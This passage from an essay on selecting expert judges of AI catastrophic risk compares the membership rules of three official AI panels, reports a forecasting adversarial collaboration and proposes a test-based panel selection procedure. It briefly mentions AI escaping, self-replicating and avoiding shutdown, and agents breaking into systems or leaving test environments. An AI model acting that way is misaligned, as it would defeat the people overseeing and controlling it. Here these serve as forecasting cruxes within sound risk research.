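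The remaining defence is that skills carry over from one field to another. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. But the two tasks were very similar, and psychologists have found little evidence that skills carry over between very different tasks. People may also apply a familiar routine where it doesn't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. Scientists asked for a probability of extinction may be doing something similar.

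The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises a fair objection by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If AI companies could decide who counts as an expert on AI risk, they could dismiss every critic as a trespasser. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think trespassing is justifiable more often than most philosophers recognise, provided the trespasser has relevant skills and evidence and knows when and to whom to defer.

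Ballantyne recommends that people working on hybridized questions learn the other field, answer only the part they know, or work with people from the other fields, and he suggests that perhaps "we should never trespass alone". An organiser choosing judges can check whether candidates defer to experts in other fields. A candidate who says "if an AI escapes, the damage depends on things a security engineer knows better than I do" is a better prospect than an equally famous one who never defers to anyone.

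### How official panels choose their members

Three official bodies already gather experts to assess AI risks. The International AI Safety Report began with the governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The EU's scientific panel helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
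|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Over 100 contributing experts, plus an advisory panel | 40, for three years | 60, for two years |
| Who chooses | The chair appoints the writers, and governments nominate the advisers | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
| Publications | No stated requirement | "Outstanding expertise", with no stated publication requirement | A PhD or equivalent experience, and "proven scientific impact" |
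| Independence | Reports should be open about contributors' interests | Members disclose conflicts of interest | No job or contract with an AI provider, and public declarations of interest |
| Geography | One adviser for each nominating country or organisation | At most two members of any nationality | At least four fifths from the EU and three associated countries |

The rules for the International AI Safety Report were written before its first edition and appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the chair, Bengio, the final say on scope, writers and wording. For the latest edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The advisers gave only technical feedback (Bengio, 2026, list of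 contributors), and under the rules, those who still disagree with the chair can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The choice of one highly cited scientist as chair therefore matters far more than the choice of any adviser.

Governments considered more than research when nominating advisers. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page for July 2025 lists Canada's chief science adviser, Sony's chief technology officer and a deputy general counsel from the US Department of Commerce, along with professors. The advisers are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and a senior official may be more useful for that than a scientist.

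The UN panel drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the Secretary-General to weigh expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. No more than two members may come from the same institution. The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, as co-chairs.

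In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says that three UN bodies independently reviewed the candidates for the AI panel. But the criteria don't show how reviewers weighed expertise against balance, so an outsider can't tell why one strong candidate was chosen over another. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026 (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*), and the Inquirer quotes the US complaint about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel. The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military AI, which excludes some plausible routes to catastrophe.

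The EU has the most detailed rules. Candidates had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, which include forecasting AI's capabilities and risks, misalignment and loss of control (European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025)). They also had to declare five years of jobs, consultancies and research funding. Each of 30 countries gets at least one member if it has a qualified candidate, so geography can decide up to half of the 60 places. The call sets no limit per institution. The panel the Commission announced in June 2026 includes three academics from one Cambridge research centre and two former members of that centre (University of Cambridge).

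The EU's ban on ties to AI providers deals with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it can also affect which opinions the panel hears. It would probably exclude LeCun, who chairs an AI company. Whether it would exclude Bengio depends on whether his non-profit counts as a provider. It certainly excludes scientists at the leading companies, who have early access to new models.

None of the three bodies requires a candidate to have made a scored forecast. Their rules favour qualified people whom many governments will accept, which is reasonable for bodies that need governments to listen. But the rules give no particular reason to think the members are well calibrated.

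### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

An adversarial collaboration brings together people who disagree and has them work out what evidence would settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after its tournament had failed to change people's minds. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were worried (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

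Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
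| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change in the worried group was not all due to the discussion. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that powerful AI is likely, and both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks. Their estimates of the chance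 of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with someone whose estimate starts at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an answer that would lower it to 6.2% and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is 25%, because a consistent person's current estimate must equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

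One of the questions that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair, one person from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So the groups will probably still disagree in 2030, however well informed they are.

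The study can't show what experts in general think, because it had 22 participants and the organisers picked them for their disagreement. It does show that a panel's opinions can depend on one another. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since trusted colleagues might have learned something new, but it makes agreement among eleven people weaker evidence than eleven independent judgments.

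The Institute could test individual judges by asking the same people for new estimates. The sceptics in the project said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theoretical arguments would. AI agents have since broken into another company's systems, so the Institute could check whose estimates have changed as much as they said they would.

### Five methods compared

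An organiser could choose judges by any of five methods, which reward different things and have different weaknesses.

| Method | What it selects for | How people can game it | Evidence that it finds accurate judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation cutoff | Influence in a field, long careers, useful tools | Buy citations or join papers with many authors | Weak: correlations of about 0.2 on the nuclear panels, and no benefit in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment |
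| Published work on the risk itself | Knowledge of the arguments, and often prior concern | Publish many thin papers, or define the subject to exclude critics | Moderate: Franzoni and colleagues found that close reviewers predicted better but overrated their own area |
| Performance weighting | Calibrated, fairly narrow answers to seed questions | Choose seed questions that favour one side, or look up the answers | Moderate: it beat equal weighting on new questions in 26 of 33 studies, by a modest margin |
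| Forecasting track record | Attention to past frequencies, and frequent updating | Pick easy questions, or copy a market or an AI system | Strong for events within about a year, absent for extinction |
| Structured debate | Ability to state the other side's case and say what would change one's mind | Invite weak opponents, or reward polished speakers | Good for finding cruxes, untested for finding accurate judges |

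A low citation cutoff is easier to game than a high one, because a few dozen bought citations could get a marginal candidate past it. Someone can prevent this by reading three of the candidate's papers, which takes an afternoon.

AI systems that forecast almost as well as top human forecasters create a new problem for track records. A candidate can copy an AI system's answers for a few dollars, and the score will then measure the system's judgment. An organiser who wants to know how candidates think now has to watch them forecast, or at least question them about their reasons.

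Performance weighting and track records both reward accuracy. For performance weighting, an organiser can test a panel on seed questions within a day if the answers already exist, while a track record takes months or years to build. Structured debate is probably most useful after the organiser has chosen the panel by other means, to find out why its members disagree.

### Choosing 15 people from 200 candidates

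These methods can be combined. Suppose a government has 200 applicants for a panel of 15 and publishes the following rules before it sees any names.

1. Candidates need three publications or two years of professional work on AI, computer security, weapons or the way institutions handle dangerous technology. Staff read the work and ignore its citation count. Suppose 150 people pass.
2. The 150 disclose their jobs, investments, grants and clients over the past five years, and the government publishes the list. Suppose 15 refuse, leaving 135. At most three panel members may work for AI companies, and at most three for organisations that campaign about AI risk.
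3. In supervised sessions, the 135 give probabilities for 40 seed questions about AI results due within six months, such as test scores, security incidents and company decisions. Staff calculate each person's Brier score when the answers arrive.
4. Before the test, each candidate also privately estimates the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of people by 2100. Staff sort the candidates by this estimate into three groups of 45 and take the five best scorers from each group.
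5. Each of the 15 publishes an estimate, the reasons for it, and an event that would change it, with the size of the change.

Suppose, as before, that accuracy on AI risk correlates 0.3 with test scores and 0.12 with citations. The 15 most cited of the 200 candidates would then have an expected advantage of about 0.22 standard deviations over the average candidate. The expected advantage would be 0.51 for the 15 best scorers of the 135, and 0.50 for the best five scorers from each group. Requiring a spread of views therefore barely reduces expected accuracy, as long as accuracy is unrelated to views about long-run risk, as it was in the 2022 tournament. The procedure is no better than citation rank if test scores correlate less than about 0.14 with accuracy on AI risk, and nobody has measured that correlation.

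Forty questions can identify poor forecasters but can't rank good ones precisely. Suppose the events are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening. A candidate who always says 80% will beat one who always says 70% only 73% of the time, tie 11% of the time and lose 16% of the time. AI results also tend to be correlated, so the organiser should mix subjects, because 40 questions about test scores would amount to far fewer independent ones.

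Individual estimates are important because an average can hide how much the members disagree. If five members say 0.1%, five say 3% and five say 20%, the mean is 7.7% and the median is 3%. A minister needs to know that the panel is split, and what each group thinks would change its mind.

At 15 minutes a question, the 135 candidates would spend 1,350 hours on the test. At $100 an hour, that would cost $135,000, not counting the cost of writing the questions, which is cheap for a government but not for a newspaper. The six-month wait is a bigger drawback because the field changes so fast. Organisers could shorten it by asking about recent results that candidates are unlikely to have seen, though such questions test knowledge more than foresight.

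Famous scientists might refuse to sit a test, though some already make forecasts for the Institute's expert panel. Those who refused could still present their arguments to the 15 as witnesses. A more serious weakness is that the three groups divide up whoever applied, so a campaign that persuaded 60 like-minded people to apply would shift the boundaries between groups and the panel's balance. Publishing the estimates of all 135 candidates would make such a campaign easier to spot, and inviting some candidates from several professions would make it harder to carry out.

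The most serious objection is that no seed question resembles a catastrophe. Organisers can get a little closer with conditional questions, such as whether staff will notice within a day if an AI agent leaves its test environment. These can be scored only if the condition occurs, so organisers would need a lot of them. Even then, none would show whether someone can judge when a failure would spread beyond anyone's control. If skill on seed questions is irrelevant to that judgement, the government will have paid for a test that chose judges about as well as drawing names at random within each group. It would still have 15 competent people with varied opinions and known interests.

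Existing panels could try the test without changing how they choose members. If each of the UN panel's 40 members answered 20 questions a year, each would have 60 scored forecasts by the end of the three-year term, and the General Assembly could look at the scores before deciding whom to reappoint.
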